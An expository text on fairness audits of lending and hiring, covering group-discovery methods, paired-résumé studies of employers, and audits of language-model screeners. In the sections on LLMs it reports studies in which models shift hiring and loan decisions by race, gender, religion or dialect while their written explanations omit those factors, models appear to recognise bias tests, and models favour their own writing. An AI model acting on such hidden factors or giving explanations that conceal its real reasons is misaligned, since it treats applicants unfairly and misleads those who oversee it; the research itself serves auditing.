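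The case against adding Android users to the list seems strong, but it is much weaker against Wachter's other proposal, a "right to reasonable inferences". Under this right, a company would have to show beforehand that its data are acceptable to use, relevant to the decision and statistically reliable. The furniture company would have to justify ten features instead of a million groups. It could probably show that phone type predicts default, but it would still have to argue that this is a good enough reason to use it.

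### Asking people and measuring places

A company could also look for vulnerable groups by consulting the people its system affects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% compared protected groups, 19% used socioeconomic factors, 14% used clinical factors, and 5% used institutional or system factors. In three projects at Stanford Health Care, the researchers found that ethics consultations, designed mainly to bring out conflicts of values, also helped identify vulnerable groups specific to each project.

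In lending, a consultation might reveal that some people order after midnight because they work night shifts. It would be less likely to reveal that Yahoo users do badly, because those users have no reason to suspect it and don't know each other. Consultation works best for groups whose members already recognise what they share, and members of many of Wachter's groups don't.

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025) propose measuring people's surroundings instead of their personal traits. Their "social determinants" are conditions shared by people in the same place or institution and shaped largely by social forces, such as school funding or pollution. A zip code doesn't qualify because it is only a label, and a government can't improve it the way it can improve the schools there.

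Comparisons by race and sex can miss differences in local living conditions. In California census data, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one US healthcare system with uniform guidelines, the median age at which white women had their first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between rich and poor areas.

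Tang and colleagues also warn that remedies based on one trait can hurt disadvantaged people who don't have it. In their mathematical model of college admissions, a quota for minority applicants can leave non-minority applicants from the poor region facing tougher competition than minority applicants from the rich region. They assume that preparation depends only on region, so the model leaves out racial discrimination within schools.

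Tang and colleagues propose "social determinant parity", which compares a system's outcomes in more and less deprived areas. The furniture company could have done this with the addresses it already held. If refusals rose steeply with deprivation, the footprint would probably be penalising poverty. But the comparison would miss poor people in rich areas, and a lender could misuse the deprivation index to refuse people from deprived places. Tang and colleagues intend it for auditing and would keep exact addresses in restricted storage.

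### Searching for groups without labels

Consultations and area statistics require some idea of where to look. A computer can instead start from a model's mistakes. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) explains that when there are no group labels, methods generally try to improve results for the worst-served group, whoever is in it.

Suppose a shop lets 400 customers pay by invoice and all of them pay. Its model would have refused 8 of them. Four of the 8 ordered between 1 and 3 a.m. on phones that were 4 to 6 years old. The other four ordered between 1 and 3 p.m. on phones that were 0 to 2 years old.

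An analyst sets a clustering program to find two groups. The program takes two customers as starting centres, say the ones at 1 a.m. and 1 p.m., and assigns everyone else to the nearer centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until no customer changes group. Here the final centres are 2 a.m. with a five-year-old phone and 2 p.m. with a one-year-old phone.

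The analyst now knows where the mistakes are, but not whether they are unusually common there. The next step is to assign each of the 400 customers to the cluster whose centre is nearer. If 20 belong to the night cluster and 380 to the afternoon cluster, the model wrongly refuses 4 of the 20 night customers (20%) and 4 of the 380 afternoon customers (about 1%).

A subgroup search tests descriptions of groups directly, without clustering. The program calculates the error rate for Android users, then for Android users with Yahoo addresses, and so on, and reports the groups with the highest rates. The descriptions are easier to understand than clusters, but there are far more of them to test.

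Developers can also build the search into training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a small group has little influence. Training against the worst-served region instead looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{r} L_r(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's settings and $L_r$ is the average error in region $r$. Typically a second model looks for regions with large errors and gives them more weight, the first model retrains, and the two repeat this many times. Suppose an alternative model would wrongly refuse 1 of the 20 night customers and 12 of the 380 others. Ordinary training prefers the original, which makes 8 mistakes instead of 13. Training for the worst-served region prefers the alternative, because its highest error rate is 5% instead of 20%.

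The regions need a minimum size, or the worst one will be a single unlucky customer. Training that focuses on the worst errors can also give extra weight to cases that no model could predict. Berg and colleagues report that 10–15% of the defaults in their data were fraud, and the extra weight may go to those.

### Chance findings and clusters that mean nothing

The night cluster may be an accident, because the computer tried many sets of customers. If the 8 mistakes had fallen at random among the 400 customers, the chance that at least 4 would land in one particular set of 20 is about 1 in 3,500. But a search through 10,000 sets of that size would find, on average, about three such results by luck. Clustering the mistakes has the same weakness, because the program forms its groups around the mistakes.

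A standard correction divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a result would need less than a 1 in 200,000 probability of arising by chance, and the night cluster would not meet that threshold. A better check is to wait for new customers. If the model would also wrongly refuse 4 or 5 of the next 20 people in the cluster, the problem is probably real. For rare groups, though, collecting another 20 people may take so long that the model has changed by then.

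A cluster can also pass this check and still have no social meaning. People who order at 2 a.m. on old phones might be night workers, students, parents of small babies or a mixture. Asking for three clusters instead of two, or measuring the phone's age in months instead of years, could produce different groups. This is a serious problem for law, because nobody can claim to belong to a group that exists only under one choice of settings. It matters less for repairing the model, since the shop can give less weight to the hour of the order whoever these customers are.

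Some researchers assume that clusters will match familiar groups. In *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023) removed gender from the Adult census data, used a neural network to compress each person's remaining details, and sorted people into two clusters. They then used the cluster labels in place of gender in existing fairness methods, and report results comparable to those with the real labels. But the Adult data include the categories "husband" and "wife", which Sharma's test flagged as proxies for gender, so gender may be unusually easy to recover there. A result for one trait in one data set doesn't show that clusters of loan applicants would match any group that people recognise.

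The results also depend on what counts as a mistake. In the college-list example where college itself matters, 10% of graduates of the listed colleges default. A model that predicts a 10% default rate for them makes no error on average, but if the lender refuses them all, it refuses the 90% who would have repaid.

As at Upstart, the lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, so it can't see which refusals were mistakes. The only direct way to find out is to lend to some of those people. Before October 2015, the furniture company came close to doing this for its smaller orders. It offered payment by invoice to nearly 97% of those customers, and about 2.5% of the buyers who chose it defaulted.

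## Names on résumés: paired applications to employers and language models

An employer's records have the same gap as a lender's. They show which applicants the firm called, but not whether it would have called the others under a different name. Economists get around this by sending employers paired applications from fictitious people with different names. A name isn't on any list of protected attributes and doesn't make anyone better at a job, but it affects who gets an interview.

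### Why the names have to be random

In a paired application test, a researcher sends or scores two applications that differ in only one feature and compares the decisions. The comparison of loan quotes for Howard and NYU graduates was a small test of this kind, though Upstart attributed part of the price difference to the timing of the quotes.

Comparisons of real applicants can mislead because employers see details that survey data leave out. Randomly assigning names to résumés avoids this problem. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 résumés, some strong and some weak, and flips a coin for each to decide whether the name at the top is Greg or Jamal. Each name will get about half of the strong résumés and about half of those that reach a manager on a bad day. Random assignment balances even factors the researcher never measured. With enough résumés, the two groups differ systematically only in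 the name, so a gap in callbacks too large for chance must come from the name.

### Two studies of employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. They answered most ads with two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

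In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, résumés with white names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with Black names 6.45%. An applicant with a white name would need to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. Having a white name increased callbacks by as much as eight extra years of experience would. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers stop reading when they see a Black name. This would fit the figures, but the study did not observe employers reading the résumés.

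Four résumés per ad can't establish much about any single employer, especially when nobody got a call at 83% of the ads. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, therefore applied to each firm many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 108 very large companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, all in different counties. A job normally received four pairs of applications, spaced a day or two apart so that the employer wouldn't notice the experiment. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, which is proportionally much smaller than the 2004 gap.

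The gap in contact rates between the two groups varied widely across firms. An average firm received only about 390 applications from each group, so chance alone could easily move its gap by two or three points. After Kline and colleagues removed the estimated effect of chance, the gaps still had a standard deviation of 1.9 points across firms. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The economists flagged 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should produce only about one false alarm among them.

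The average gender gap was close to zero, but the standard deviation across firms was 2.7 points, because some firms favoured men and others women. Pooling all the firms would have hidden these differences.

The racial gaps varied little between the outside companies that ran firms' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences. Gaps were much smaller at firms that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which may mean that personnel practices matter. An employer that treats applicants differently because of the race it infers from their names has committed disparate treatment, whatever its motive. It is less clear whether statistics from invented applicants would be enough on their own to win a lawsuit.

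### What people read into a name

Researchers assign names to résumés, not races, so their conclusions about race depend on how employers interpret the names. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 people online which race they associated with various names. Gaddis chose the first names from New York birth records, which also give the mothers' education.

| Black first names, by how many of the mothers had attended college | Read as Black |
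|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% |
| Middle half | 76.8% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% |

In the records, about 92% of the children with each of the names DaQuan and Jabari have Black mothers. But 13% of the mothers of children named DaQuan had some college education, compared with 57% for Jabari. People also read Black first names as Black more often with a typically Black surname (82.5% of the time) than with a typically white one (66.5%).

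When employers don't recognise the race a name is meant to signal, the test underestimates discrimination. If employers penalise applicants they take to be Black by 4 points, but a quarter of employers don't read the name as Black, the measured gap will be 3 points. Gaddis describes three similar hiring studies from about the same time with quite different results on race. The one that found no racial discrimination had paired ordinary or white first names with Black surnames.

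The names that nearly everyone reads as Black tend to come from less educated families, so a researcher who uses only those names also signals class. For *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) surveyed 11,530 people, who expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. Even when a description gave the person's degree, respondents placed people with Black names in a lower class than those with white names. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

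Bertrand and Mullainathan found no sign that Black names from better-educated families got more callbacks than other Black names, though they should have if employers were reacting to class. Among people named Aisha, 77% had mothers with a high-school diploma, compared with 31% for Latonya, yet résumés with the name Aisha got callbacks 2.2% of the time and those with Latonya 9.1%. These callback rates are noisy because each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés, but Kline and colleagues, with a far larger sample, also found no significant differences between first names within the same race and sex.

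This is fairly good evidence that employers were sorting by race, though they may still have assumed that all Black applicants come from poorer families. Crabtree and colleagues explain that researchers can treat such an assumption either as part of how racial discrimination works or as a flaw in the experiment, to be fixed with better-matched names. The first view seems right for legal purposes, since an employer that rejects Jamal because it assumes Black applicants grew up poor is still using race.

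### Language models as screeners

Employers increasingly use language models, programs that read and write text, to screen résumés. These models are easier to test than people because an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the answers.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications, one with a white name and one with a Black name, closely following Kline and colleagues' design. Each model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. Its gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as the employers' gap.

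Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues think developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutral. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

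### Adding a company and a hiring target

Earlier audits had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove the gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still held with more realistic requests. They put different names on real information technology résumés and included one of four anti-bias instructions. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Most versions left out a detailed job description, so they were still simpler than real screening requests.

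Without the added details, the gaps were close to zero. When given details about Meta and limited to a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each accepted Black candidates at rates 6 to 9 percentage points higher than white candidates. For Mistral Small, a model with downloadable weights, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

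When the three commercial models had to reason in writing before they answered, the gap disappeared, but it returned under the top-10% rule. The written reasoning did not help detect it. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender cue changed, and its explanations never mentioned either trait.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from the résumés and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. In the Upstart loan quotes, by contrast, a Howard degree was associated with a higher price.

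### Editing race out of the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove race and gender from the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. They ran the model on invented scenarios about Black and white people, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference between the averages. After rescaling, this gives a direction $u$ along which the model's activations differ by race. They then changed each activation $v$ to

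$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the activation's position along that direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If Black candidates average 2 on this scale and white candidates 6, a résumé at 5.5 moves to 4, and so does every other résumé. The rest of the activation stays as it was. They made the same change for gender, at every layer of the model.

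In the four edited models, the gaps fell below 2.5 points and usually below 1. Scores on a test of general knowledge dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also shrank the gap between colleges, although the scenarios used to find the direction had nothing to do with colleges. This suggests the models used the college partly as a sign of race.

The method needs access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. Someone also has to name the trait first, and nobody would look for a direction for Android users, for example, unless they already suspected that phones mattered.

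### Why audits of models disagree

The age of the model and the detail in the request explain some of the conflicting results, but the task given to the model also matters. In a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues, models favoured some groups when choosing between candidates but penalised the same groups when setting salaries. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of the job ad could reverse the gap between white and non-white candidates, with inclusive language helping non-white candidates and language about cultural fit hurting them.

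Auditors also signal group membership in different ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that both the size and the direction of a gap depended on the cue. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés set in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from their hobbies. They gave better results to men with Chinese or Caucasian cues than to women with Malay or Indian ones, so models don't always favour women and minorities.

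The newest replication tested another explanation, the format of the question. In Lukk's study of charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. The study sent 40,726 requests containing applications that differed only in the name to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

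None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. On a five-point scale, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than white names, half of Lukk's figure. The gap in yes-or-no decisions was 0.2 points, well within the range expected by chance. The data ruled out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's in hiring, but were too imprecise to rule one out in lending and triage.

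These results conflict less with Karvonen and Marks's than they seem to. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal requests, with no company description and no top-10% rule, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gaps in similar settings. Testing the newer models with the company descriptions would show whether the larger gaps have disappeared.

The models may also have recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of one application under four names, the models tied all four every time. They described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when later asked its purpose. But they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect identical content. When the applications varied in quality, the models offered that explanation only 2% of the time. In those rankings, the candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place, at least as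 much as any group gained or lost.

In one of the study's own checks, rewording the instructions seemed to cut Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the Black and white names in that subset were on different applications. Comparing names on the same applications reduced the effect to 0.01 points.

### What a name test misses

A paired test changes the name and holds every other feature fixed, including any that stand in for race. It can therefore detect disparate treatment based on the name but not the disparate impact of a college list. The lender that rejected everyone from the colleges on list H would pass, because replacing Greg with Jamal would not change its decisions. Philosophers dispute whether changing a name amounts to changing someone's race, but a paired test only has to show that the name changed the decision.

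Auditors can vary only the features they think of, unless a program proposes features for them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) describes a preference that changing names would not reveal, because both applications in a pair normally have the same text. This preference could cost interviews for people who wrote their own letters or used a chatbot the evaluator doesn't favor.

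The gap also doesn't show what share of real applicants lose out. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model in Gao and colleagues' study, changed its answer in 15% of the pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points. Real applicants also differ from invented ones. Only about 19% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a first name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did. Bias matters most for applicants near the cut-off, so an employer with many vacancies and few weak applicants may turn away almost nobody because of it.

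The number of employers that use the same model also matters. If five employers each reject 20% of applicants independently, all five will reject about 3 applicants in 10,000. If they all run each résumé through the same model with the same instructions, they will all reject the same 2,000. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases across language models to unequal rates of rejection by every employer, which an audit of one model at one employer can't measure.

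## An automated search for features that sway language models

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for features that change a language model's hiring, loan and university admission decisions but don't appear as reasons in the explanation it writes before deciding. An employer who reviewed only those explanations would miss such features. The researchers had one language model propose features, to include ones auditors might not think to vary, and a program test them on other models.

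### From 30 applications to a list of features

The hiring task uses 1,336 résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, and the loan task uses 2,500 invented applications. A program sorts the applications into ten clusters of similar texts and picks three from each. The clusters serve only to vary the sample, not to represent groups of people.

OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and lists features that might sway a biased person. It proposed 260 features for hiring, including gender, résumé length and willingness to relocate. It also writes instructions for adding and removing each one.

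A cheaper model follows the instructions to produce two versions of each application. For example, one version of a résumé might say "Fluent in Spanish", while the other doesn't mention Spanish. Another model checks whether the two versions differ in anything else that could matter, and the program drops a feature if fewer than 75% of its sampled pairs pass. After this check and the removal of duplicates, 90 hiring features and 152 loan features remained.

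Next, the model under test gives an explanation and a decision for each application in a sample of the originals. If more than 30% of the explanations cite a feature as a reason, the program drops that feature. It tests the rest in rounds, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number each time. In each round, it compares the decisions on the two versions of each application. Where the decision changed, it checks the explanations again and drops any feature cited in more than 30% of those cases. It stops testing a feature early when the evidence is very strong or has almost no chance of becoming strong enough, which cut costs by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000.

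### Counting flipped decisions

Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés, each with and without Spanish listed. It accepts both versions of 400 résumés and rejects both versions of 500. Of the remaining 100, it accepts only the version with Spanish for 70 and only the version without it for 30. The gap in acceptance rates is (70 − 30) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

Some decisions would flip even if Spanish made no difference, because the models' answers vary at random. But those flips would go in either direction equally often, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split. If $b$ decisions flip one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

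$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

For 70 and 30, this is 1,600 / 100 = 16, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.006% of the time. For 65 and 35, it is 9, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time.

Either result would be convincing if Spanish were the only feature tested. Because the program tests many, it applies the standard correction of dividing the 5% threshold by the number of features. With 80 features the threshold is about 0.06%, so the 70–30 split passes and the 65–35 split doesn't.

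### What the search found

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. All date from 2025 and newer models have replaced them, so the exact gaps may differ in current models. The table lists the features that passed every step in the hiring and loan tasks.

| Task | Feature that raised approval | Models affected | Gap in points |
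|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronouns or description | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-associated name or affiliation | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish ability | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

The gender and race results are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found by hand. Spanish ability, good English and formal tone were new findings. No US law lists any of the three as a protected attribute, though errors in English may indicate national origin, which is one.

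The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4. In one pair of loan applications, both under the name Miguel Garcia, only a sentence about religion differed. The model rejected one, citing his debts relative to his income, and approved the other, saying his creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Across the 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than members of the majority religion. When the decision flipped, only 12.4% of its explanations cited religion.

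Another pair of applications featured a janitor who earned $156,564 a year. The model's explanation described this income as suspiciously high and a possible sign of fraud when the application listed him as Caucasian, but as strong when it listed him as African American. The example also shows a weakness in the invented data, since few real janitors earn that much and a real lender would want to verify the income.

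Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination may have overshot, as Gao and colleagues had proposed. Wang, Shen and Thaler tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) by comparing ten models with their unaligned versions. Alignment is the later training that adapts a model to human norms and preferences. The advantages for women and for Black candidates were about five times as large after alignment. Across all the aligned models they studied, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical white candidates.

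This is good evidence that alignment produces the gaps, but overcorrection is only part of the explanation. Before alignment, the models hardly responded to qualifications either, and alignment increased the weight they gave to qualifications to three to five times its earlier level. Alignment also more than doubled a penalty against disabled candidates, whom aligned models chose 6% less often. The reported results of the automated search don't include disability, even though it is a protected attribute in employment.

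### Rewrites that change too much

The hardest step is changing one feature without changing others. The quality check removed 42% of the proposed features across the three tasks, and 65% in hiring. Shortening a résumé, for instance, also removed accomplishments. The rewriting model varied school prestige by replacing a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, and it made candidates look younger by deleting most of their work history.

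Dropping these features was right, but it left the search with no test of a candidate's age or the prestige of their college. College was the disputed feature at Upstart and Earnest, and age is a protected attribute. The program accepts features that people propose, so a person could propose both and write cleaner pairs for them.

Some rewrites that passed the check also look confounded. In the study's example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants money to "just relax and have some great times" on vacation, while the formal applicant wants a vacation with family. A lender might respond to the family rather than the tone. One of the Spanish rewrites added experience in bilingual education, which changed the applicant's qualifications as well as the language.

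The researchers followed up on the Spanish result by comparing Spanish with French, German and Mandarin. In a first round of 200 résumés per language, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 percentage points in all four models tested. French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that Spanish partly signals ethnicity, because a general preference for languages should have helped French speakers too. But 5 points is only ten résumés out of 200, and none of the four languages passed the full series of tests. The four models also did not include QwQ-32B, which produced the original Spanish result.

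### Duplicates and confidence intervals

The study reports 52 gaps across the three tasks, but these involve only about six kinds of feature. Gender appears under six labels in the hiring task, such as "Favors Male – Gender" and "Favors male – gender", because o3 generated several ways to vary it. When these versions agree, the result is less likely to depend on one set of rewrites, but the versions are not separate discoveries.

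Only 35 of the 52 gaps (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. The other 17 have intervals that include zero even though they passed a much stricter test than the usual 5% level, probably because the study used the Agresti–Caffo method, which is designed for two separate groups. In the Spanish example above, the model accepts 47% of résumés with Spanish and 43% without. If these were different people's résumés, the interval would run from −0.4 to 8.3 points. Because they are the same 1,000 résumés, an interval that uses the pairing is narrower, at about 2.1 to 5.9 points. Upstart's paired comparison of two lending models gained precision in the same way.

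The intervals that include zero are therefore a weaker reason for doubt than they appear. A better reason is that selecting only results that pass a strict test tends to exaggerate their size. When the researchers regenerated the rewrites for nine hiring features three times and tested them on the smaller Gemma model, no gap changed direction, and most moved by less than a point. But Spanish raised acceptance by only 0.7 to 2.6 points, less than willingness to relocate, which raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points. The search had not flagged willingness to relocate, so a feature missing from the list may still have an effect.

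Repeating the whole search also gives somewhat different lists. In five runs of the loan task on the same model, the search found gender every time, English and formal tone four times, and minority ethnicity twice.

### Features the model admits to using

The search deliberately excludes features that appear openly in a model's explanations, including some with the largest effects. Living near the job raised a candidate's chances by 20 points in one test, and a statement about taking online courses raised them by 18. Good English raised them by 21.5 points in hiring, but it appeared in 79% of the model's explanations, so the program excluded it from the hiring results and reported it only for loans.

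This filter makes sense for testing whether explanations can be trusted, but it is a drawback for finding latent sensitive attributes, because a feature can exclude a group whether or not the model mentions it. An auditor looking for disparities should keep the features it discards.

The filter also makes models hard to compare. For one race-related feature in the admissions task, 67.5% of Grok's explanations mentioned race, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. The program can count even a dismissal, such as "irrelevant to financial underwriting", as citing the feature. Grok's list of hidden features is therefore short partly because its explanations mention demographics so often.

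To check the method, the researchers instructed one model to favour or penalise particular features. The search found 34 of the 40 preferences they told the model to hide, and correctly filtered out all 40 they told it to state. All six misses came from the filter, which wrongly treated ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the feature. Examining only a model's decisions can also miss differences inside the network. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models can represent people from different groups differently even when tests of their answers detect no gap.

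### When a shift in decisions is unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and say that a person still has to judge whether the shift is unfair. For example, an employer with Spanish-speaking customers has a good reason to prefer candidates who speak Spanish, but the job in this test, at Meta, didn't require Spanish.

Formal tone is harder to judge, because careless writing may help predict repayment. At the German furniture shop, customers who typed their names and addresses without capitals defaulted more often. The loan task can't test this link, because the applicants are invented and nobody repaid or defaulted. A real lender could test whether tone predicts default among people with the same credit record, and whether penalising an informal tone rejects one group more than another.

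### Dialect

Dialect is a feature of writing with a much closer link to race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest. The researchers gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") and the other in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). They also used tweets in each dialect that were not matched in meaning. The requests did not mention race.

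Researchers prompted 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, to match writers of African American English and standard English to occupations. The models linked African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and standard English to jobs such as professor and economist. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions of African Americans when prompted about them directly, but only negative descriptions of people who wrote in the dialect. Training on human feedback had improved models' descriptions of African Americans without clearly changing how they treated the dialect.

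The models are obsolete, and matching a tweet to an occupation is very different from screening a résumé, but later work found the same split in newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, whether people seemed hireable. On average, Black names raised the share of yes answers by about 3 points, while African American English lowered it by about 30. Each effect had the same direction in all 19 models. The size of the dialect effect is uncertain because the figure comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions, but an audit that changed only names would have missed the dialect penalty.

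Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors could most easily see. The usual remedies have had mixed results. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias persists whether a model rates texts separately or together.

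Race may not be the whole explanation. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models on housing-related descriptions and found a penalty for Nigerian Pidgin as well as for African American English. Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige within Nigeria, did better in some contexts. A dialect can act partly as a proxy for race and partly as a mark of low status. When a job doesn't require standard written English, the penalty excludes people for something unrelated to their work.

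### Résumés written by AI

Whether an applicant used a chatbot to write their résumé is a newer attribute that no law lists. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots were common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each résumé, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original.

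The larger models strongly preferred their own work. After adjusting for measures of writing style and content, the study estimated that GPT-4o would choose its own version 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time, a gap of 82 percentage points. For the other large models, the gap was at least 67 points. Better writing could explain some of this preference, because no set of measures fully captures quality. But the three models that the researchers compared with human raters tended to pick their own summaries even when the raters preferred the human version.

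The term "self-preference" may be too narrow. GPT-4o often chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own, so part of the effect seems to be a preference for a style that many models share. This preference could also affect the search for hidden features, because formal, error-free text resembles what models write. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recommends using one model family to write test résumés and another to score them for this reason. Arcuschin and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to write the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, though the effect should largely cancel out if both versions in a pair were rewritten to the same degree.

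To estimate the effect on applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. The screening model chose four of ten résumés, five with human-written summaries and the same five with summaries written by the model. The versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

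Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the summaries reduced its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Having GPT-4o vote alongside two small models with little self-preference reduced the figure to 30%. But small models may be worse at recognising good candidates, so an employer using the vote would need to check whether the shortlists got worse.

Later research found smaller effects when models could see more of the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, 11 models wrote cover letters for the same candidates and nine models scored them out of 10. When the scoring models saw only the letter, the most favored writer gained 0.45 points and the least favored lost 0.53. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest gain fell to 0.12 points. Style, such as readability and how closely the letter matched the job advertisement, largely explained the preferences.

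Even so, in the worst combination of writing and scoring models, about 8% of strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the writing model they had used. The lowest-ranked letters came from small models that people can run free on a laptop. If applicants with less money rely on those models, a preference for polished writing will also favour people who can pay for a better model.

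## Mobley v. Workday: proving bias without seeing the system

Researchers can test a language model on thousands of invented résumés and count its answers, but a real applicant usually gets one rejection email with no reason. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, was rejected more than 100 times by employers that took applications through Workday, a California software company. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Nearly four years later, the court has ruled several times on who may sue and for what, but has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

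### What a hundred rejections can show

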